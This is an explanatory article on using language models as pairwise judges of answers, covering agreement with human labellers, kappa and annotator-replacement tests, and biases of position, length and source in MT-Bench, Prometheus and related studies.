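# LLM judges in pairwise comparison: overall agreement with people and hidden biases by source, length and category

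## How a language model compares two answers and how it is checked against people

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can both write text and grade it. An LLM judge is a language model used to assess answers from other models or from people. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives one question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers adopted the method because many questions to a chat assistant have no single correct answer that a program could check, and because human grading is slow. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues found in *GDPval* (2025) that an expert needs more than an hour on average for one comparison of work products such as slide decks and spreadsheets.

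### One comparison, run twice

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a full example. The question is about business etiquette in Japan. One answer came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, an open model that the same group had trained. Both answers list seven points, and both cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining.

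Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and gave it a question with two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". They instructed it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. GPT-4 had to write a short explanation and then end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, so that a program could read the verdict.

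When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 picked it, writing that it was more detailed and covered more topics, such as dress code and language. Zheng and colleagues then swapped the order and ran the prompt again. This time GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer, writing that it was more detailed and covered more topics, such as titles and eye contact. The two explanations use almost the same wording to support opposite verdicts, and every point they mention does appear in the answer they favor.

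Position bias is a preference for whichever answer sits in a given place, whatever it says. The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues adopted, is to run every pair in both orders, count a win only when the same answer wins twice, and record a tie otherwise. They also mention assigning the order at random, which needs only one run per pair and lets the errors cancel over many pairs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing LLM applications, keeps the double run but adds the option of sending a pair to a person if the verdict changes with the order.

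How often the rule applies depends on the judge and on how close the answers are. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 17 judges on question pairs from MT-Bench, Zheng's benchmark of open-ended questions. The verdict changed with the order on 3.5% of pairs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.9% for the small model Qwen 3 8B, with a mean of 9.9%. The closeness of the answers matters at least as much. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs that set GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 65% of pairs in which GPT-3.5 had written both answers. The ties in a table of results therefore include both pairs that the judge called equal and pairs on which its verdict changed with the order.

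The main alternative to pairwise comparison is to score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. This scales better, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but it can miss small differences between answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that pairwise judging agrees better with people but is also more affected by superficial traits such as tone.

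Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. When they rewrote a judge's rejected answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the preference reversed in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% when the judge scored each answer alone. Pairwise judges also rarely declare ties. On pairs built to follow instructions equally well, four judges declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% when they scored the answers separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise found that pairs with nearly equal separate scores still got a pairwise winner, and often a different one on another run.

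### From verdicts to win rates

Evaluators are rarely interested in a single verdict. They collect hundreds and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that a given model or source wins. This figure depends on how they count ties. Suppose a model wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 25 and ties 30. Its win rate is 64% if ties are excluded, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 75% if the evaluator reports "wins or ties" together. All three conventions are in use, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

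Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on long office projects partly by comparing their submitted files in pairs. It converts the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players' ratings corresponds to an expected win rate. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judge for each comparison comes from a panel of three models, each from a different developer, which is meant to reduce favouritism toward any one model family.

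Developers also use pairwise verdicts to choose which version of a prompt or product to release, and to label training data. In training, the judge marks the better of two answers, and another model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names this use, known as learning from AI feedback, and model evaluation as main reasons for the recent interest in pairwise judging. Biased verdicts mislead people who read the resulting rankings, and when the verdicts serve as training labels, the bias can also affect how the next model behaves.

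### Checking the verdicts against people

To check whether a judge can be trusted, evaluators have people label some of the pairs it compares, called the validation set. The agreement rate is the share of these pairs on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person agree on a randomly chosen question.

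The treatment of ties also changes the agreement rate a good deal, so rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Two raters who choose at random agree a third of the time when there are three possible verdicts, and half the time when ties are removed. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and human labellers agreed on 66% of 1,343 votes with ties included and on 85% of 859 votes without them. Patwardhan and colleagues used another rule for the automated grader they trained, giving half credit when one side says "tie" and the other names a winner. Random choice among three verdicts would earn 56% under that rule.

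People also disagree with each other, so a model's agreement with people is usually compared with the agreement rate between two people on the same pairs, not with 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues measured 65.7% agreement between their grader and the experts, and 70.8% between one expert and another, with half credit for ties in both figures.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other by siding with the majority, without being any more perceptive than they are. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds.

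Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate to expect if each rater kept its overall habits but the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Chance level is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Take 100 invented pairs, each with one long and one short answer, and no ties:

| | Person chose longer | Person chose shorter | Total |
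|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose longer | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Judge chose shorter | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two agree on 65 + 15 = 80 pairs, so $p_o$ = 0.80. By chance they would both choose the longer answer in 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 of cases and both choose the shorter in 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so $p_e$ = 0.62. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47.

Kappa depends on how one codes the verdicts. Suppose the table recorded "first" and "second" instead of "longer" and "shorter", and the order had been random. Each rater would then choose "first" about half the time, $p_e$ would be 0.50, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.60. Norman and colleagues found an extreme case in RewardBench, a benchmark that by default puts the better answer first in every pair. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so kappa is exactly zero for every judge. After they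 shuffled the order, 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

On MT-Bench, the same 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, while their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Some of this gap probably comes from the treatment of ties, although Norman and colleagues attribute all of it to chance agreement. Their agreement rate excludes pairs that people called ties, whereas their kappa appears to include them. With two verdicts used equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, higher than any of the judges reached. They are still right to recommend reporting kappa alongside the raw agreement rate.

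### Two meanings of bias

A validation set can also be divided into subgroups, each made up of pairs that share a recorded attribute, such as one source, a large length gap or one category of question. For example, the invented table above could cover the pairs with a large length gap. In that table, the judge chose the longer answer 80 times and the person 70 times.

That ten-point difference is a group-wise bias, a systematic gap between the judge's verdicts and people's verdicts within a subgroup. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines this bias formally for judges that report a confidence. Let $f(X)$ be the judge's stated probability that people will prefer the first answer in pair $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. The subgroup's pairs are split into bands by confidence, and its bias is the average of $Y - f(X)$ in the band where that average is furthest from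 zero. Without the bands, the errors of a judge that is too sure of some verdicts and too unsure of others could average out to zero.

Causal bias is a change in verdict caused by changing an attribute while the content stays the same. Swapping the order of two answers is the simplest test for it, because only their positions change. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias this way for judges that score single answers. Under its definition, an edit that preserves an answer's facts and logic should not change the expected score. One of the paper's edits adds a line attributing the answer to an extremist.

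A judge can have a group-wise bias toward longer answers even if length has no causal effect on its verdicts. Suppose that the longer answers in the table's 100 pairs also tend to have headings and bullet points, and that the judge responds to this formatting more strongly than people do. The group-wise bias is real, and anyone who uses this judge on similar pairs will see longer answers win too often. But if adding more plain prose to the plain answers doesn't change the verdicts, length has no causal effect on the judge. A judge may also favour padding for its own sake and still choose the longer answer exactly as often as people do, because people like padding too or because another of the judge's biases offsets the effect.

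Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe a related problem with reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preference during training. If the gloomy answers in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing average scores will suggest that tone has a large effect on the model's scores even if it has none. To isolate tone, they had a language model rewrite each answer with only the tone changed. But GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too, whatever the instruction, so they had each rewrite changed back to the original tone and compared the two rewrites, both now free of typos.

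Measuring group-wise bias requires human labels in every subgroup of interest. Causal bias can be measured without human labels, as long as the edit to an answer reliably changes only the feature being tested. But without labels, the test doesn't show which verdict was correct, the one before the edit or the one after.

Researchers and developers disagree about how much of this checking a judge needs before its verdicts can replace human ones. Some think a judge is good enough if it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This position is associated with MT-Bench and, for judges trained on written rubrics, with Prometheus. Others object that people cannot tell from one agreement figure which way the judge errs, and so whom its errors favour. Those who take a more statistical approach accept that judges are biased and propose using labelled pairs to estimate the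 bias in each subgroup and correct for it. Still others would test individual decisions by changing the order of the answers or a source label to see whether the verdict changes.

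## The case that human-level agreement is enough: MT-Bench

People who evaluate chat assistants already accept that human labels are noisy, because a different few labellers would have voted somewhat differently. If a model disagrees with a labeller no more often than a second labeller would, replacing the person with the model should add no more noise than the evaluator already tolerates. Zheng and colleagues made this argument standard in 2023. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, the same level as between two people, and proposed LLM judges as a fast substitute for human evaluation.

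They needed a substitute because the usual benchmarks didn't measure what users liked. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, barely separated chat assistants from the base models they were built on. A version of the open model Vicuna-7B, trained on only 3,000 conversations, scored 37.3 on MMLU, against 35.2 for LLaMA-7B, its base model. When GPT-4 graded both models' answers to open-ended questions out of 10, the Vicuna model got 5.95 and LLaMA-7B got 2.74.

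### Eighty questions and 3,000 votes

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has two turns. In one writing question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. Six models answered all 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

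The 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues counted them as experts. Each judged at least 20 questions, for about $35 an hour, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. They read nearly the same instructions as GPT-4 and did not know which model had written which answer. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, they could look at a reference solution. For second turns, GPT-4 received both complete conversations in one prompt. In an earlier design with separate prompts, it had sometimes mixed up which assistant had said what.

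Zheng and colleagues counted agreement first with ties, including verdicts that changed with the order, and then only on votes where both sides named a winner. These are the results for the first turn:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| With ties | 66% (1,343 votes) | 63% (721 votes) |
| Without ties | 85% (859 votes) | 81% (479 votes) |

On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of comparisons with ties included and 85% with ties excluded. People agreed with each other on 67% and 82%, respectively.

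Combining the two first-turn counts gives a rough breakdown of the disagreements. GPT-4 and a person chose opposite winners on about 10% of votes, slightly less often than two people did (about 13%). In both comparisons, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner on about another 24% of votes.

If the votes are independent, GPT-4's four-point lead in the tie-free count has a margin of error of about four points, so the evidence that it matched human agreement is stronger than the evidence that it did better. Parity is also below the best possible score, which Zheng and colleagues took to be the rate at which individuals agree with the majority vote. That rate was 81% with ties and 90% without, and GPT-4 was 15 points below it with ties and 5 points below it without.

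The tie-free figure also makes order-sensitive judges look better than they are. Claude-v1 agreed with people on 85% of votes without ties, the same as GPT-4, but on only 54% with ties. Its verdict often changed when the order of the answers was swapped, and those cases counted as ties, which the tie-free figure excludes. That figure therefore covers only 48% of the votes for Claude-v1, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

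### The check against ordinary users

Graduate students voting on 80 prepared questions are not typical users, so Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models their own question and vote for the better answer. They sampled 3,000 of the first 30,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors on 87% of votes when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included, close to the MT-Bench results. Agreement between humans was not measured on Arena, so these results support the level of agreement found on MT-Bench but not the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

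For most purposes, win rates matter more than single verdicts, and the win rates from LLM judges closely followed those from people across models on both MT-Bench and the Arena. GPT-4's agreement with people on individual pairs rose from about 70% when the two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when their win rates differed most. GPT-4 therefore disagreed with people most often when the models were closely matched, which is where a wrong verdict usually does the least harm.

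Because of this pattern, the headline agreement figure depends on which models are tested. LLaMA-13B had no chat training and lost most of its comparisons, and each easy win over it raised the average. A developer comparing two versions of one product should expect agreement nearer 70% than 85%.

*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, uses a judge that scores each result. The higher score matched the human choice in 72.4% of 2,990 annotations that named a winner. This was more often than two annotators agreed with each other, although only 154 pairs had more than one annotator. The judge's agreement with people was close to chance when the scores were less than two points apart, and reached 87% when the gap was above ten points. *ReFigBench* therefore sensibly treats gaps below two points as ties.

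### The biases that the 2023 study found

Zheng and colleagues looked for four weaknesses in their judges, and argued that some were minor and others could be reduced. Their scores are for models from early 2023 and are now out of date, but later researchers have reused several of the tests.

In the position test on pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, compared with 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1. Claude-v1's inconsistency came partly from a bias toward the label "Assistant A". Changing the labels raised its consistency to 56.2% and reduced the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer from 75% to 11.2%. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

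The length test used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges had correctly called ties between identical answers, so testing them only on identical answers would have missed the problem.

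To see whether LLM judges favour their own answers, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under those judges with its win rate under people. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers declined to conclude that the judges favoured themselves, because they had little data and could not restyle an answer without also changing its quality. These gaps come from the same win-rate comparison that they describe as a close match, so a close match across six models can evidently include a large error on one of them.

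GPT-4 also made mistakes when judging mathematics answers, even on a problem it could solve. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280. As a judge, it saw one answer of $115 and another of $295, worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, and then wrongly added them up to $295. On ten such questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, though it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. Having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate run and adding that solution to the judging prompt as a reference worked best, reducing the failures to 3.

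A defender of the human-level standard can accept that GPT-4 has these biases, because it had them when it reached 85% agreement and they did not pull it below the human rate. Some labellers were also willing to change their vote after reading GPT-4's reasons. This argument holds for the average over the pairs in the study, but it is weaker for a set of pairs that are mostly padded lists, or arithmetic without a reference answer.

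### Borrowing the human baseline

The 81% agreement rate between people has since become a general benchmark. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on a system for personalised emotional support, uses MT-Bench's 63% and 81% as reference points for its own judges. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions, reports 85.6% to 96.9% agreement between its judge and experts and notes that this surpasses MT-Bench.

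This use is hard to justify. How often two people agree depends on who they are, what they are judging and how different the answers are. Students choosing between two travel blogs will probably disagree more often than doctors checking an answer against a case report. If those doctors agreed with each other 98% of the time, a judge that agreed with them 90% of the time would be clearly worse than a doctor, despite exceeding 81%. Showing that a judge matches people requires measuring both agreement rates on the same pairs.

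Even papers that use the same MT-Bench votes often report on different data. *Judging the Judges* (2026) counts 3,355 comparisons and samples 400. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 in their re-run with 21 newer judges. *Rating Roulette* (2025) keeps only pairs with at least two human votes, which leaves 761, and 599 of those have exactly two. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* takes the majority vote on each pair, which gives 709 comparisons. It also counts 65 labellers instead of 58, probably because some of the original researchers voted too. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from how they filtered the votes rather than from the judge.

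### Judging the judge as one more annotator

Since 2025, researchers sympathetic to the human-level standard have tried to make it stricter. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models as judges of factual answers. Three trained annotators and each model compared 1,994 answers with a reference answer and gave full, partial or no credit. This is not pairwise comparison, and the reference makes the task more clear-cut.

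A model first had to correlate with the average human score at 0.80 or more, and 36 did. Correlation alone is too weak a test, since a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly with people. So Han and colleagues added a second step based on Cohen's kappa. They took each model's average kappa with the three annotators and computed

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

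where $\mu_{\text{human}}$ is the average kappa for the people and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is its spread. They called a model human-like if $z$ was between −1 and 1, and 23 models qualified. Four more scored above 1, meaning that they agreed with people more than people usually agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than a person or just ignore the subtleties that divide people.

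The bar for human-level agreement is lower than it sounds, since models passed with kappas as low as 0.753, while the average kappa between two people was 0.801. The human average in the formula shifts with the model under test, so a judge that agrees less with people can also be compared with a lower human average. One model with a kappa of 0.780 scored almost exactly at the human average, with a $z$ of −0.04.

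Passing this test shows only that, when grading factual answers against a reference, the model agrees with trained annotators about as well as they agree with each other. It does not justify using the model to choose between two open-ended answers. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest $z$ of all 54 models, but its kappa on MT-Bench was the second lowest of 21 in the re-run by Norman and colleagues. A pass also doesn't show the direction of the remaining disagreements, since a lenient judge and a harsh one can have the same kappa.

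### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from a researcher's choice between recruiting another person and using a model. Their test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items.

It leaves out one annotator at a time. Call the annotator left out $j$. On every item, the researcher checks whether the model or annotator $j$ better matches the labels of the remaining people. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which $j$ does at least as well as the model. Items on which they do equally well count toward both. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis

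$$\rho_j^f \leq \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

at the 5% level, after a correction for running several tests at once. It passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ represents the money and effort that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that over 100 items the model and an annotator do equally well on 70, the model does better on 12 and the annotator on 18. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.88. The model beats this annotator with an allowance of 0.2, despite doing better less often, but not with an allowance of 0.1. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset once the allowance exceeded 0.3, and almost none did below 0.05.

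A pass therefore justifies using the model's labels in place of another annotator of the same kind, on the same task, if the researcher is willing to give up as much accuracy as the allowance permits. It does not show that the model is as good as a person. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers should justify the allowance they choose and report how well the annotators agreed. They also recommend testing each domain separately and reporting how many the model passed, because results can differ between domains. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape.

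Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. There, with the basic prompt, none of the six models beat any of the annotators, even with the expert allowance of 0.2. After filtering for people who had labelled enough items in common, only three annotators and 120 items were left, with about two labels per item. Leaving out one annotator therefore usually left a single person to compare with. The test puts the burden of proof on the model, and with so little data and so much disagreement between people, a model as good as a person could easily fail. The result shows that these labels are too sparse to justify replacing the annotators by this standard. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the students, so it doesn't contradict the result from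 2023.

The test can also be too easy to pass. In one set of ratings of news summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the top score would pass. They offer a correction that gives more weight to items with rarer labels.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether agreement among the three labels falls. By default it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. Across 18 models, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. Results on a set of images with known labels give some direct evidence that the test picks out good annotators.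 Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Pairwise preferences are a harder case for the test. In most of the datasets where people chose between generated outputs, their agreement was below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when agreement is below 0.2, because a model that labels at random can start to pass when it is below 0.1.

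This kind of test also can't detect a mistake that the model shares with its annotators. If both prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the model passes. A model can also pass when all annotators are pooled but fail for some groups of them. Omar and colleagues checked this on a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, dividing the annotators into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the pooled ratings, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

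## The case for a judge trained on written rubrics: Prometheus

GPT-4's instructions on MT-Bench listed several qualities to weigh but not how much weight to give each. Some researchers think this leaves too much to the judge's discretion. They think a judge deserves trust if its users can state the criterion, its developers trained it for judging, and outsiders can inspect it.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Prometheus* against relying on GPT-4 as a judge. OpenAI does not disclose how GPT-4 works and can change it without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Grading four models in four sizes on 1,000 test items could also cost more than $2,000. The open alternatives covered only broad qualities such as helpfulness, while a user might want to know whether a message is formal enough to send to a boss. Their model, Prometheus, is open and receives a rubric with every answer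 it grades. The rubric describes one criterion and what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5.

### Building the first Prometheus

Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics themselves. They expanded these to 1,000 by showing GPT-4 four at a time, asking it for a new one, and having it paraphrase the results. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, 20,000 in all, each with a reference answer that deserved a 5. It also wrote five more answers to every instruction, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score. The team trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model on these 100,000 examples to write the feedback first and then the score.

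Each prompt specified a score, and GPT-4 wrote an answer meant to earn it rather than grading an existing one. The label on each answer therefore records its intended quality, not a person's opinion of it.

If the better answers had also been longer, the new judge could have learned to reward length. To prevent this, the prompt gave the number of sentences in the reference answer and required the same number at every score. The answers were around 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, whatever their score.

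This keeps the judge from learning a preference for length from the training data. But the data contain few long, bad answers alongside short, good ones, so the judge doesn't learn to resist such a preference, and any that Llama 2 already had could remain. Kim and colleagues found that the answers Prometheus graded in testing had similar lengths at every score. But they note that these answers included no adversarial cases, and they leave open whether trained judges have a length bias.

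### The correlation of 0.897

In the main test against people, crowd workers scored 45 answers, each with its own rubric. Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with theirs, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4 reached 0.882 and GPT-3.5 only 0.392. With only 45 answers, Prometheus's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.82 to 0.94, so its lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence that it agrees with people more closely.

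The 45 items left out mathematics and coding, and one of the paper's examples suggests why that matters. A C++ program was supposed to count how often a given word appears in a file, but it overwrites that word with each new word it reads, so it counts every word. Using a rubric about correctness, GPT-4 found the error and gave the program 3 out of 5, while Prometheus called it correct and gave it 5.

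In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) tested the first Prometheus on FLASK, a larger benchmark with 2,000 answers and 12 fairly broad criteria. The 13-billion-parameter model's correlation with people was 0.449, compared with 0.897 on the 45-item set and 0.679 for a newer GPT-4 on FLASK. Some of the drop probably comes from FLASK's answers being harder to rank, since their scores bunch up near 5, whereas GPT-4 wrote some of the answers in the 45-item set to cover the whole range from 1 to 5. The 0.897 figure is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will do on ordinary answers.

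### Prometheus 2: pairs made from scored answers

The first Prometheus could compare two answers only by scoring each one separately, and if the scores tied, the team had to rerun it until they differed. For the second version, Kim and colleagues turned the existing data into pairs. Five answers to an instruction make ten pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 pairs, covering the same 1,000 criteria. The answer with the higher score counted as the winner. GPT-4 was told which answer had won and wrote a comparison explaining why.

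Five annotators checked 200 of these explanations and found that 99.5% fitted the verdict and 98.5% fitted the criterion. These figures don't measure whether people would have chosen the same winners. Prometheus 2 also learned to reason towards a verdict from explanations that GPT-4 wrote when it already had the verdict.

The team started from two open models by the French company Mistral, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. They trained one copy of each to give scores and another to compare pairs, then merged the two copies by averaging their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training:

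$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

Here $\theta_d$ are the weights of the scoring model, $\theta_p$ are those of the pairwise model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The final models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which drops a random part of the changes made in training and scales up the rest before merging.

On three sets of human-labelled pairs, the merged Mixtral model averaged 79.2% agreement, against 75.3% for a single model trained on both kinds of data. The gain for Mistral-7B was only 0.4 points. Merging two models trained on the same kind of data did not help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two tasks. Kim and colleagues say they cannot fully explain this benefit.

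### What the eight test sets cover

Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus 2 on four sets of scored answers and four sets of pairs. These are the results on pairs for the larger model, with ties excluded where the set has them:

| Test set | Pairs, including ties | Criteria | Reference verdicts from | Mixtral before training | Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | 221 | 4 | People | 77.4% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
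| MT-Bench votes | 3,360 | 1 | People | 71.4% | 72.0% | 79.9% |
| Auto-J Eval | 1,392 | 1 | People | 73.5% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Preference Bench | 2,000 | 200 | GPT-4's data | 84.0% | 90.7% | 85.5% |

The main promise of Prometheus is that it can judge by any criterion the user writes, but the three human-labelled sets of pairs cover only six criteria in total. Preference Bench covers 200. The team built it in the same way as the training data, by having GPT-4 write answers to match given scores and using those scores to decide the "correct" verdicts. Prometheus 2 beats GPT-4 there, probably more because it was trained on similar data than because it judges better.

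Three of the four sets of scored answers also take their reference scores entirely from proprietary models. The fourth, FLASK, has scores from people as well. Half of the eight test sets therefore can't reveal a bias that Prometheus shares with those models.

Training improved Mixtral's agreement with the MT-Bench votes by about half a percentage point. The published percentages imply that only about 1,020 of the 3,360 pairs remain after ties are removed, so this gain amounts to five or six pairs. Prometheus 2 reaches 72% agreement, which falls short of the human-level standard on this set, since Zheng and colleagues found 81% agreement between two people on the opening questions. Training brought clear improvements on the other two sets.

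HHH Alignment divides its 221 pairs into helpfulness (59), honesty (61), harmlessness (58) and other (43), so one pair changes a group's score by about two points. The larger Prometheus 2 model chose correctly on 56 of the 58 harmlessness pairs but only 33 of the 43 "other" pairs. The second result is about 77%, with a margin of error from about 62% to 87%. The smaller model's group scores add up to 169 correct pairs, or 76.5%, but the paper reports an overall score of 74.7% for that model.

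### An independent test for bias

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, ran the kind of adversarial test that the first Prometheus paper had left for later. They assembled 80 pairs in which the worse answer has some attractive feature, such as greater length or a reference to a specific study, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. Length was the feature in 17 pairs, which gave 34 runs. The smaller Prometheus 2 model chose the better answer in 6 of these runs, the larger one in 5, and GPT-4o in 31. Random choice would be right in about 17.

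Park and colleagues looked for biases in pairs that several judges, including Prometheus 2, had got wrong, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses and its error rates don't represent everyday use. But they also tried each suspected bias on further examples and kept it only if most models did worse on those too, so the biases are unlikely to be due to chance. In the same study, both Prometheus 2 models agreed with people on about 74% of MT-Bench comparisons, but readers could not have predicted from that figure how the models would do when the longer answer was wrong. Swapping the order of the answers also changed their verdicts on 18% to 20% of MT-Bench pairs.

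In one example, the instruction is to write a quick adventure story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". Prometheus 2 compared a short story that uses both words with a long one, about a captain, a treasure map and a dragon, that uses neither. It picked the long story, calling it "more detailed and engaging", and wrongly stated that both stories contained the required words.

Park and colleagues suggest that trained judges favour long answers because the preferred answers in their training data mostly come from GPT-4, which tends to write at length. This doesn't fit Prometheus well, since its training answers were about equally long at every score. Its preference for length more likely came from its starting model, Mixtral, which was right in only 12 of the 34 length runs before any training as a judge. Seventeen pairs are too few to show that the training made this preference worse,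 but the training clearly didn't fix it.

Training a judge on counterexamples may work better than training it on answers of equal length. Park and colleagues trained a judge based on Llama 3 with and without 8,504 extra pairs in which the losing answer is attractive but contains a serious error. The extra pairs raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 85.0% on all 80 test pairs and from 76.5% to 85.3% on the length pairs. They warn that such data could also create the opposite bias.

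### What a judge inherits from its teacher

A judge trained on another model's evaluations may also learn to prefer that model's writing. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares Mistral-7B judges trained on evaluations by GPT-4 and by GPT-3.5. The judge trained on GPT-4's evaluations was more accurate on standard benchmarks, but it ranked GPT-4's own answers too highly. It did so even when it was trained only on cases where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same label. The preference therefore seems to come partly from the written feedback, not just the labels.

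In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related bias, in which a judge favours models trained on its own answers. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge both versions. On average, each judge gave the version trained on its answers a win rate 23.6% higher than the mean of the two judges' win rates for that version. The effect disappeared when they paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead, so judges do not always favour models trained on their answers.

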